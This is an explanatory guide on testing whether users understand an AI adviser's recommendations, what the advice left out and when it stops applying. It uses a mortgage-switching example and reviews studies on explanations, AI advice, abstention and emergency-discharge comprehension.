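| 4 | "About how much would that be?" | £150 a month, or about £1,800 a year | The size of the benefit |
| 5 | "What would your friend have to pay or give up? Is there anything else?" | A charge for leaving the old deal, and being tied in for another four years | The downsides |
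| 6 | "About how much would it cost to leave the old deal?" | About £3,600 | The size of the exit charge |
| 7 | "After one year, would your friend have saved more than it cost to leave, less, or about the same? Why?" | Less, because the savings would be only £1,800 | Comparing a monthly saving with a single payment |
| 8 | "Priya switches. Eighteen months later, she sees a cheaper deal with another lender. What would happen if she moved to it?" | She would have to pay another charge | Applying the lock-in to a case |
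| 9 | "What would happen to the £180,000 debt over the four years?" | It would stay the same | Belief in a benefit that doesn't exist |

The sixth question reveals that leaving the old deal costs money, so it has to come after borrowers have had two chances to mention the charge themselves. The seventh question should also offer "I don't know". Without the follow-up "Why?", a borrower who guessed among the other three answers would be right a third of the time.

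Suppose a borrower rates their understanding at 5, then tells the friend, "You'd save £150 a month." When asked about costs, the borrower says, "There's some sort of fee," and estimates it at "a few hundred pounds". The borrower thinks the friend would be well ahead after a year "because the fee is so small", and that Priya could change deals for free.

This borrower knows the benefit and its size. They also know there is an exit charge, but they mention it only when prompted and badly underestimate it. That underestimate led to their wrong answer about the first year, so the answer isn't evidence of a separate problem with comparing the two amounts. The adviser stated the £3,600 plainly, so its developers might try putting the charge next to the monthly saving. The mistake about Priya is different, because the adviser never mentioned the new lock-in. The developers need to add that to the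 advice before they can test whether borrowers understand it.

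## Testing whether users know what the adviser did not know

Users' knowledge of missing information is harder to test than their knowledge of benefits and downsides, because the advice doesn't state what is missing. The advice to switch mortgages includes the exit charge, so a borrower who forgets it can scroll up and find it. But the advice doesn't mention selling the home, so a borrower can read every word and still not notice that the adviser never asked about a sale.

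Asking users "What did the adviser not know about your situation?" is a weak test of understanding because almost any answer is true, including irrelevant details. A borrower who guesses "probably my credit score" would be right about many chatbots. People also tend to guess when they have no real answer. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation, argues that people sincerely give poorly grounded reasons for their own choices because "they do not know that they do not know" the real causes. Users have even less evidence about an adviser's reasoning than about their own.

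After users name something the adviser didn't know, it helps to ask, "How could that change the advice?" A borrower who answers, "If we sold within two years, we'd lose money," has identified missing information that matters. One who said "my credit score" but can't explain what difference it would make may have been guessing.

### Three kinds of gap

A recommendation can leave out a fact for three reasons, and the user should respond differently to each:

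| Kind of gap | In the mortgage example | What the borrower can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user never gave the fact | The borrower may move next spring | Tell the adviser, or work out the effect of a sale |
| The adviser had the fact and ignored it | The borrower typed that their partner's parental leave starts in May, when the £3,600 charge would be hard to pay | Point this out and ask again |
| Nobody has the fact | Mortgage rates may fall next year | Decide whether they could live with either outcome |

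Users often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, Bean and colleagues gave participants scenarios that included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, compared with 66% to 73% in their conversations with participants. The models sometimes misread what people wrote, but people also told them too little. In the sampled conversations, 16 users began with an incomplete message, and nine of them never added any symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say.

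A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, about equally often. Newer chatbots may be better at getting the necessary information from users.

An incomplete transcript doesn't prove that the user misunderstood anything. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose, knowing the chatbot didn't have them, and then used them to check its suggestions.

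Developers can't easily use simulated users to find out what real users leave out. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, compared with less than 35% for real participants. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than the real participants did.

Facts that the adviser had but ignored are harder to identify, because they appear in the transcript whether or not the adviser used them. Testers can change a fact, run the conversation again and see whether the recommendation changes. They need to run each version several times, because a different recommendation after a single run might not be due to the changed fact. In the Oxford trial, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down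 in a dark room.

A good question for testing whether users recognize facts that nobody has is "Could the adviser have found this out by asking you?" The answer is yes for a borrower's plans to sell and no for next year's mortgage rates. A borrower who thinks the adviser knows where rates are heading has misunderstood the advice, even though the adviser did nothing wrong by leaving future rates out.

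### Feeling well informed

People are poor at noticing that they have been told only part of a story, so asking users whether the adviser had enough information would be a simpler but unreliable test. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people in the US read about a school whose water supply was running out and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

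People who read only one side's arguments rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. But the missing arguments had a large effect on what people recommended. In the control group 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

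Some participants then read the other side's arguments. Afterwards, they recommended a merger about as often as the control group, and their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. They were willing to use the missing information once they had it, but its absence hadn't bothered them earlier.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that participants had no way of knowing what the researchers had withheld, and reply that people are often in this position outside the laboratory. Their measure of adequacy also combined five qualities, including how believable and trustworthy the article was, so it may have been insensitive to the amount of information. Unlike these readers, a borrower knows what they typed and what they left out, but they may still need prompting to think about it.

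### What people read into clear explanations

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test directly whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw predictions of whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on seven measurements such as age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). For 101 participants, the predictions came from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. For the other 99, they came from a decision tree, which works like a flow chart.

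Each participant saw four types of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and patient. Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

One explanation, for example, was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model. Users could tell from it whether glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each measurement's influence.

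| Type of explanation | What it showed | Right when the explanation settled the statement | Right when it did not | Who was more confident when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | About 24% | No clear difference |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much each measurement matters overall | 68% | About 20% | People who were wrong |
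| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% | No clear difference |
| Model architecture | The formula or flow chart itself | 50% | About 27% | People who were wrong |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so for three of the four types, participants did worse than chance at recognising that the explanation didn't settle the question.

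Participants most often read too much into the two clearest explanations, which they also rated the easiest to understand. But only the counterfactual's lead in the fourth column is statistically clear, and the statements differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. Participants who did well on the statements that the explanations settled did not do noticeably better on the others. Testing whether users understood what an adviser said is therefore a poor way to measure whether they know what it left out.

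Average confidence was 72 for statements that the explanation settled and 67 for those it didn't. When the explanation settled the statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, for all four types. When it didn't, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Overconfidence is probably part of the reason, but some people who correctly chose "cannot infer" may have given a low rating because they were unsure whether the statement was true, even if they were sure that the explanation didn't settle it.

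The method would also work for advice. Testers could ask borrowers to mark "Leaving the old deal costs £3,600" and "This is the cheapest deal you could get" as "true", "false" or "the advice doesn't say". A borrower who marks the second statement true has assumed that the adviser compared every lender.

Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of only 1.9 of their eight answers, although it was correct for four. Some may have failed to see the gap, while others may have suspected it but felt that "cannot infer" was a lazy answer. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations, a weakness that any such test would share.

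### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Advice from an AI can make people much less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had picked questions it nearly always got wrong.

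In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. The other experiments had similar results. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. People with the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

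Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, people who could choose to consult the AI did so less often and declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2% when no money was at stake. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same incentive but no AI declined 41% of the questions.

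These experiments don't show whether people know what an adviser was missing, because the questions were about films. The advice was also almost always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether the effect would be as large with a reliable adviser. It would make sense for people to say "I don't know" less often after reliable advice. Still, people usually take a comprehension test just after reading a confident recommendation, when they may be least inclined to say that something is missing.

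In the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every question, people without the AI declined only 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess. Testers who want honest "I don't know" answers should probably leave confidence ratings until the end.

### Advisers that sometimes give no advice

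An adviser can draw attention to a gap in its knowledge by declining to make a recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this, analysing data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants made each decision alone, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

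One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would make a recommendation only when it judged that its input would help. For two of the middle four decisions, this group saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% to 53.3% when advice had been withheld earlier. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance. The self-rated experts who always received advice became less receptive as the experiment went on, and occasionally withholding advice seems to have prevented this. It may also have spared them some work, since those who sometimes went without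 advice reported less mental effort.

None of this shows that people understood why the advice was missing. The experiment withheld it at random, so a participant who thought "this one must be too hard for the AI" was wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues also excluded people who failed a check on whether the AI would always give advice, so the results cover only people who knew it might not.

Developers who use this approach could ask users, "Why was there no recommendation here?" If the only message is "No advice available", users will have to guess. A message such as "I can't recommend a deal until I know whether you plan to sell within two years" explains the reason and shows them which fact to supply.

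An adviser can also warn that its recommendations tend to be less reliable in cases like this one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group also saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, which helped them judge when to trust its predictions. But a user who knows that an adviser is often wrong in cases like this one may still not know which fact it lacked.

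### Sorting the facts

A practical test begins by asking users, "What else should the adviser have asked before recommending this?" This open question comes first because the next part of the test reveals the answers.

Borrowers then see a list of facts in random order. For each fact, they answer "Is there any sign that the advice took this into account?" with "considered" or "not considered". The question is about signs because borrowers can check the conversation for them but can't see how the adviser reached its recommendation.

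| Fact | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the loan | Considered | The monthly saving depends on it |
| The current interest rate | Considered | The monthly saving depends on it |
| The new interest rate | Considered | The monthly saving depends on it |
| The charge for leaving the old deal | Considered | The adviser stated it |
| The date when the offer expires | Considered | The adviser stated it |
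| Whether the borrower plans to sell | Not considered | The borrower never gave it |
| Whether the borrower plans to repay part of the loan early | Not considered | The borrower never gave it |
| The partner's parental leave | Not considered | The borrower mentioned it, but the adviser ignored it |
| Whether mortgage rates will fall next year | Not considered | Nobody knows |
| Whether the borrower will lose their job | Not considered | Nobody knows |

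All ten facts are relevant to a mortgage. If one of the facts the adviser lacked were obviously irrelevant, people could identify it as missing without having read the advice.

The score has to reward people for telling the two groups of facts apart, and not for being generally suspicious or generally trusting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides one. The hit rate is the share of missing facts that a borrower correctly marks "not considered". The false alarm rate is the share of considered facts that the borrower wrongly marks "not considered". The score, called d' ("d-prime"), is:

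d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. Suppose a borrower marks four of the five missing facts "not considered", but also two of the five considered ones. The hit rate is 0.8 and the false alarm rate is 0.4, so:

d' = z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

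Someone who can't tell the two groups of facts apart scores about 0 on average. A borrower with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2 would score 1.7.

A borrower who marks every fact "not considered" finds all five missing facts, and would get full marks if testers counted only hits. But the false alarm rate is also 1, so d' should be 0. Because z is infinite for a rate of 1, the rates must be adjusted before d' can be calculated. The usual method is to add 0.5 to the number of "not considered" answers in each group and 1 to the number of facts, which makes both rates 5.5 ÷ 6 = 0.92. The two groups should be the same size, because otherwise the adjustment changes the two rates by different amounts. With eight missing facts and four considered ones, the adjusted rates would be 0.94 and 0.90, and the same borrower would score 0.3 instead of 0.

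The score also accounts for reluctance to say that something is missing, which may have affected the study by Xuan and colleagues. Suppose one group of borrowers has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, while another has rates of 50% and 14%. Both groups have a d' of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling the facts apart, although hit rates alone would suggest that the second group knows much less about what the adviser missed. The second group is only more reluctant to say that something is missing. If a new version of an adviser sounds more confident and the hit rate drops, d' can help show whether users understand less or have just become more trusting.

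With only ten facts, one borrower's score is very imprecise. If the borrower in the example had made one false alarm instead of two, d' would have risen from 1.1 to 1.7. The scores are more useful when averaged over many borrowers to compare versions of the advice.

An average d' can also hide the most important mistake. Borrowers could score well by recognising that the adviser can't predict interest rates or redundancies, even if most of them thought it had allowed for a sale. Developers should report separately how many borrowers spotted each missing fact, and ask borrowers how the most important ones could change the advice. A borrower who marks the sale "not considered" but says it would make no difference has noticed the gap without understanding why it matters.

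## Testing whether users know when the advice stops applying

A borrower may notice that the adviser never asked about a sale but still not know how soon a sale would have to happen to make the advice wrong. It is also easy to lose track of the conditions under which advice stops applying, because they matter only later.

### Five kinds of lapse condition

A recommendation can stop applying because of a date, an event, a threshold, a change in the user's circumstances or new evidence. Sam has the same mortgage and advice as the borrower in the earlier sections, and intends to stay for the full four years. Each entry in this table changes one fact.

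| Kind of condition | The advice has lapsed | The advice still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Sam applies on day 20 | Sam applies on day 10 |
| Event | The lender withdraws the deal before Sam signs | Another lender withdraws a similar deal |
| Threshold | The lender raises the new rate from 4.4% to 5.0% before Sam signs | The lender raises it to 4.6% |
| Change in circumstances | A new job means that Sam will sell after 18 months | A new job means that Sam will sell after 36 months |
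| New evidence | A letter from the old lender puts the exit charge at £7,500, not £3,600 | The letter puts it at £4,200 |

Here the advice holds if switching leaves Sam better off than keeping the old deal. The threshold for the new rate is 4.9%, where Sam would save half a percentage point, or £900 a year, and four years of savings would exactly cover the £3,600 exit charge. At 5.0% Sam would be £720 worse off, and at 4.6% £2,160 better off.

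New evidence differs from the other kinds because nothing about the mortgage has changed. If the exit charge was £7,500 all along, it was more than the £7,200 Sam would save in interest, so the advice was wrong from the start.

The kinds overlap, since a sale within 24 months is both a change in circumstances and a threshold. The labels are useful mainly for working out who is likely to notice that the advice has lapsed. An adviser can send a reminder before a deadline, and software that tracks mortgage products could detect a withdrawn deal or a new rate, but only Sam knows about the job. If testers have time for only a few questions, they should probably ask about changes the user would have to notice alone.

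### Stating a condition and applying it

The simplest test is to ask users, "What could happen that would make this advice wrong for Sam?" A borrower who answers "if things change" has not named a specific condition, so the tester can ask, "Such as?" The tester has to ask this before showing any scenarios, because they would give the answers away.

To test whether users can apply a condition, the tester describes Sam's situation, changes one fact from the table, and asks, "Would switching still leave Sam better off? Why?" If two facts changed at once, such as the job and the interest rate, a wrong answer could come from misunderstanding either one. The question "Should Sam switch?" would test preferences as well as understanding, as would "Would you switch?"

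The advice should still hold in half of the scenarios. Otherwise, a borrower who always says "it no longer applies" would get full marks. The pairs in the table also reveal a more reasonable mistake, which is thinking that any move cancels the advice. A borrower who thinks this will be right about the sale after 18 months, when following the advice would cost Sam £900, but wrong about the sale after 36 months, and in real life would turn down a gain of £1,800.

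Testers can choose to give credit only when a borrower gets both halves of a pair right. Someone who always gives the same answer then scores zero, and someone who guesses gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

The two versions of a scenario should be similar, but not so close to the threshold that they test arithmetic. The sale dates here are well outside the 21 to 27 months counted in the answer key as close enough to the break-even point.

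### What the FDA's table adds

When a test includes cases where the advice applies and cases where it doesn't, users can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The FDA's 2013 guidance on self-selection studies, which test whether people can apply a drug label to their own health, shows these four outcomes in a two-by-two table. The table compares whether people chose to take the drug with whether it was appropriate for them.

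Suppose testers recruit 400 borrowers who were all advised to switch. For half of them, the advice no longer applies because they plan to sell within 24 months.

| | Advice still holds | Advice has lapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower acts | 180 (right) | 120 (wrong) | 300 |
| Borrower refrains | 20 (wrong) | 80 (right) | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The guidance lists three figures that a manufacturer might choose as the main result:

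- overall accuracy = (180 + 80) ÷ 400 = 65%
- accuracy among those who act = 180 ÷ 300 = 60%
- accuracy among lapsed cases = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

Accuracy among lapsed cases is the figure to report for whether people stop when they should. It should appear alongside accuracy among cases where the advice still holds, because borrowers who refused everything would score 100% on lapsed cases. In this example, 180 of the 200 borrowers for whom the advice still held (90%) acted on it. Together with the 40% accuracy among lapsed cases, this shows that these borrowers mostly go ahead whether or not the advice applies to them.

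Accuracy among those who act suits a developer or regulator who wants to know what share of the people following the advice shouldn't be, which here is 40%. Overall accuracy makes sense when the two mistakes are about equally harmful. That is roughly true of the mortgage, where a borrower can lose up to £3,600 by switching wrongly or miss a gain of up to £3,600 by refusing wrongly. It isn't true of a drug that is dangerous for people with diabetes.

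Both of these figures also depend on how many lapsed cases the test includes. Suppose the advice had lapsed for only 40 of the 400 borrowers, and people acted on it at the same rates as before. Then 324 would act rightly, 24 would act wrongly, 36 would refrain wrongly and 16 would refrain rightly. Overall accuracy would rise from 65% to 85%, and accuracy among those who act from 60% to 93%, although nobody understood the advice any better. Accuracy among lapsed cases would still be 40%. A developer should therefore report the other two figures only if the test has about the same share of lapsed cases as real life, or after adjusting for the difference.

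But a realistic mix contains few lapsed cases, which makes the results for them imprecise. With 40 lapsed cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% runs from about 26% to 55%. With 200, it runs from about 33% to 47%. When a study would otherwise have too few people who should not use the drug, the FDA suggests adding more. It also recommends counting a study as a success only if the lower end of the interval is above the target, so 168 right answers out of 200 (84%) would not meet a target of 80%. Manufacturers should choose the main figure before the study starts, so that they can't pick whichever one looks best.

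The order of the questions matters too. In the guidance, the interviewer first asks, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then, "Why do you say that?" The interviewer asks about medical history only afterwards, because asking people first whether they have diabetes would draw their attention to the diabetes warning. Testers of a mortgage adviser should likewise ask borrowers whether the advice is right for them before asking whether they plan to move.

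People can also choose correctly because software has worked out the answer for them. Patient Care Online's *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin* describes the TACTiC trial, in which more than 90% of people using a web app correctly judged whether they could take a cholesterol drug without a prescription. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* explains that users enter their medical details, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the app determines whether they qualify. The trial focused on people who were likely to qualify, so the 90% figure may be weak evidence of how well the process works for people who don't.

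The app also checks later whether people still qualify, according to PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility*. An AI adviser could similarly ask the borrower, just before they sign, whether they now expect to sell within two years. This might prevent more mistakes than a better explanation would. But it works only for conditions the developers thought of, and only if the user returns to the adviser.

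### When to go back to hospital

Some of the best evidence on whether people remember when advice stops applying comes from emergency departments. When a doctor advises a patient to go home, that advice stops applying if certain symptoms appear, and usually only the patient will be there to notice them.

Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009), in *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, interviewed 140 patients or their carers after discharge and compared what they recalled with the medical records on four topics: the diagnosis, the care received, what to do at home, and when to return. Of the patients, 78% fell short on at least one topic and 51% on at least two. Anything less than complete agreement counted as falling short, so some shortfalls may have been small. But patients could look at their discharge instructions during the interview, according to NEJM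 Clinician, so poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Medical Xpress' *After ER visit, many patients in a fog, study finds* (2008) adds that 22% of the deficiencies concerned when to return. The other results make it possible to estimate the share of patients affected. Out of every 100 patients, 27 fell short on one topic, 31 on two, and 20 on three or four, for a total of 149 to 169 deficiencies. Taking 22% of that total gives 33 to 37, so about a third of the patients did not fully understand when to come back.

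When patients' understanding was deficient, they noticed a difficulty only 20% of the time. Patients whose answers matched the record perfectly were as likely as everyone else to say they were unsure. Asking "Is anything unclear?" would therefore have been almost useless for finding those who needed help.

Self-reported understanding was also high at other hospitals. In *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot study, only 4% to 8% of patients reported poor understanding of any topic it covered. The paper contrasts this with later research by Engel in which 79% of patients did not fully know when to return.

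How strictly a study defines a gap in understanding makes a large difference to its results. Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues (2018), in *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department*, observed doctors in Ottawa discharging 100 patients, then questioned the patients straight away. Two doctors rated the answers on a four-level scale based on likely harm. "Adequate" meant a misunderstanding they did not expect to cause harm, and "poor" meant one that could. Among the 80 patients whose doctor had told them when to return, 91% had an incomplete understanding, but 64% had a poor understanding or none. The second figure is more useful, and it was still about twice the figure for the diagnosis (29%) or the treatment (33%).

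Many patients never hear the conditions. The other 20 patients in Ottawa received no instructions about returning. *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025) followed 175 patients through two US emergency departments and found that staff discussed when to return in only 54% of cases, although 81% of the written instructions covered it. Staff checked whether the patient had understood in 53% of cases.

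Older patients also have trouble understanding instructions about when to return. In *Do Patients Understand Their Discharge Instructions?*, Syrek and Kolacki (2025) summarise a review of patients aged 60 and over. In that review, comprehension of when to return ranged from 35% to 71%, compared with 85% for the diagnosis. Syrek and Kolacki also conclude that standardised written instructions help patients understand when to come back.

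### Asking again after some time

Testing people on the day they receive advice can overestimate what they will know when it stops applying. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) tested 483 patients at a Dutch emergency department just after discharge, then phoned them two to four days later and reached 411. Half of the 483 patients had an ordinary discharge. For the other half, a nurse added teach-back, which took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds.

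One of the test questions was "Which symptoms are a reason for you to revisit a doctor?" The researchers put it only to patients whose doctor had covered the subject, which was 63% of them. The table gives the share of these patients whose answers fell short:

| | Just after discharge | Two to four days later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discharge | 41% | 51% |
| Discharge with teach-back | 8% | 30% |

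Teach-back still seemed to help a few days later, but the difference between the groups had shrunk from 33 percentage points to 21. Patients in the teach-back group had rehearsed the answers with a nurse minutes before the first test, which probably raised their early score. The researchers studied ordinary discharges first and teach-back afterwards, rather than assigning patients at random, so something else may have changed in between.

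Patients at this hospital did not usually get written instructions, but users of an AI adviser can often reopen the conversation, so their difficulty may be remembering to look. A follow-up question can test this if it doesn't mention the condition: "Does the advice to switch still hold for you today? Why do you say that?" Testers need to know what has changed in the borrower's life to mark the answer, but they should ask about that only after the borrower has answered.

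Follow-ups, like scenarios, need cases where the advice still holds. The mortgage offer expires after 14 days. If testers contacted everyone on day 20, the right answer would be "no" for every borrower who had not yet applied, and a pessimistic borrower would tend to answer correctly. Testers could instead contact a random half on day 7 and the rest on day 20. A borrower who says on day 20, "Yes, I keep meaning to get round to it," has forgotten the deadline or lost track of the date, even if they could state the deadline on the first day.

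### Predicting what an AI will say

Research on AI explanations uses a test similar to a changed-fact scenario. Participants study a model's decisions and the explanations for them, then predict what the model will decide in a new case, or in a familiar case with some facts changed. Researchers call the new-case version forward simulation. In both versions, they count accurate predictions as evidence that people understand the model.

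In an early study of explanations in dialogue, *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether a model would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions without help, which measured their intuition. They then studied more cases and could see explanations of the model's decisions. One group read a fixed report, and the other chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window that did not use a language model. After each case, participants predicted how the model would classify a slightly altered version of the person. Finally, they again predicted the model's decisions for the people they saw at the start.

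The researchers balanced the alterations so that some changed the model's decision and others did not. A test of whether users know when advice stops applying needs both kinds of case for much the same reason. Scenario writers can also learn from the pilot study, in which students struggled when the test cases differed greatly from those they had studied, and found numerical thresholds hard to memorise.

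In the final test, the chat group predicted the model's decisions better than the group with the report. The groups did not differ significantly on the altered cases, in their confidence, or in how well they thought they understood. The researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited, which weakens the result. One check, meant to catch inattention, excluded people who justified their answers with an attribute that had no effect on the model. It may also have excluded people who paid attention but misunderstood.

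In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or valley in one short stretch of each curve decided its class, but random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find. The explanation was a coloured highlight. For one group, it covered the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%.

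Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average share of predictions that were right | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
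| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Every group saw highlights, so the study can't show whether the badly placed ones misled people or just didn't help.

The averages describe few participants well. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. An average score on lapse scenarios could hide a similar split between borrowers who understand the condition and those who are guessing, so testers should look at individual scores too.

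The study also gives a reason to ask people both to state a condition and to apply it. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, only 12 described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Of the 17 people in the 85% correctness group who described the right pattern, only 8 predicted well. Some people may have learned a pattern that they couldn't put into words, and the researchers may have given others too much credit for a brief mention of "peaks". A lapse condition such as "selling within two years" is much easier to express, so people's descriptions and predictions may match more often for advice.

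Participants' own ratings were again a poor measure of their understanding. In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, participants predicted little better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct explanations. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the fully correct group (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero.

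### Predicting the adviser or judging its advice

Someone can predict an adviser perfectly and not know when its advice is wrong for them. In the mortgage example, the adviser ignored what the borrower told it about their partner's parental leave. A borrower who has noticed this can correctly predict that the adviser will recommend switching whatever they say about the leave, and a forward simulation test would count that as understanding. But the borrower also needs to realise that switching is a bad choice for a household that can't pay £3,600 when the leave starts in May.

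Conversely, a borrower may not know how the adviser would respond to news of the parental leave, but still know that they can't afford the charge, which is enough to decide whether to switch. Predicting the adviser's response is more useful for deciding whether to consult it again, because there is little point in asking about the leave if it wouldn't change the answer.

Neither experiment on explanations separates predicting the AI's decision from recognizing when that decision is wrong. Baer and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right, so anyone who predicted its decision also gave the correct answer. They point out that a real model can learn a false pattern, and an explanation that accurately described that pattern would still be wrong about the task. Mindlin and colleagues used a real model that made mistakes, but they scored people on whether they matched its decisions, without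 separating out the cases it got wrong.

Only cases where the adviser is wrong can tell the two abilities apart. Suppose a test has 20 scenarios, and the adviser makes the right recommendation in 15 of them. A borrower who can predict it perfectly and always trusts it would get all 20 predictions right. Asked what is best for the person in each scenario, the same borrower would get 15 right, a respectable 75%, but would be wrong in all five cases where the adviser was wrong. Testers should therefore report those cases separately, as with lapsed cases in the FDA's table. (Whether people who predict an AI well also make better decisions with it is another matter.)

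For each scenario, testers can ask users what the adviser would recommend and whether that would be right for the person described. They need to run the scenario through the adviser several times to mark the first answer, and they need the facts of the case to mark the second. A borrower who answers, "It would still say switch, but they'd have to find £3,600 just as one of them stops earning," has got both right.

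## Marking the answers and setting a pass mark

Open-ended answers can reveal mistakes that nobody predicted, but someone has to decide which answers are right. A marking guide gives rules for applying the answer key to them. The FDA recommends setting these rules in the study plan and documenting any that testers add after seeing the answers.

### A marking guide

Suppose testers ask borrowers, "What could happen that would make this advice wrong for your friend?" The answer key requires borrowers to know that selling within 24 months leaves the friend worse off.

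| Mark | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Names a sale and puts the limit at 21 to 27 months | "Selling in the first two years" |
| Partial | Names a sale but gives no time | "If they move house" |
| Wrong | Blank, "I don't know", or too vague to use | "If things change" |
| Dangerous | States something false that could cost the friend more than £450 | "Nothing, they're better off from the first month" |

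"Wrong" and "dangerous" are separate marks because a borrower who doesn't know may look up the answer, while one who believes something false has no reason to. The £450 limit matches the answer key's error tolerance.

Here are three answers that are harder to mark:

- "If they flog it before they've made the fee back. Couple of years, isn't it?" This gets full marks. The wording is casual, but it includes both the sale and the time.
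- "If they're moving, I suppose. No idea how soon it'd have to be." This is partial. The borrower knows what to watch for and also knows what they don't know.
- "If they sell in the first two months. After that the lower payments have covered the fee." This is dangerous, because a friend who relied on it and sold after a year would lose £1,800. A marker skimming for "sell", "two" and "fee" might give it full marks.

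The third borrower's reasoning is sound. They probably think the exit charge is about £300, which a saving of £150 a month would cover in two months. German exam law forbids examiners to penalise the same mistake twice, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal exam answers. But a comprehension test has a different purpose, and the answer is still dangerous because the friend would lose the money whatever caused the mistake. The marker should still note the probable cause, because the developers may need to fix only the explanation of the charge.

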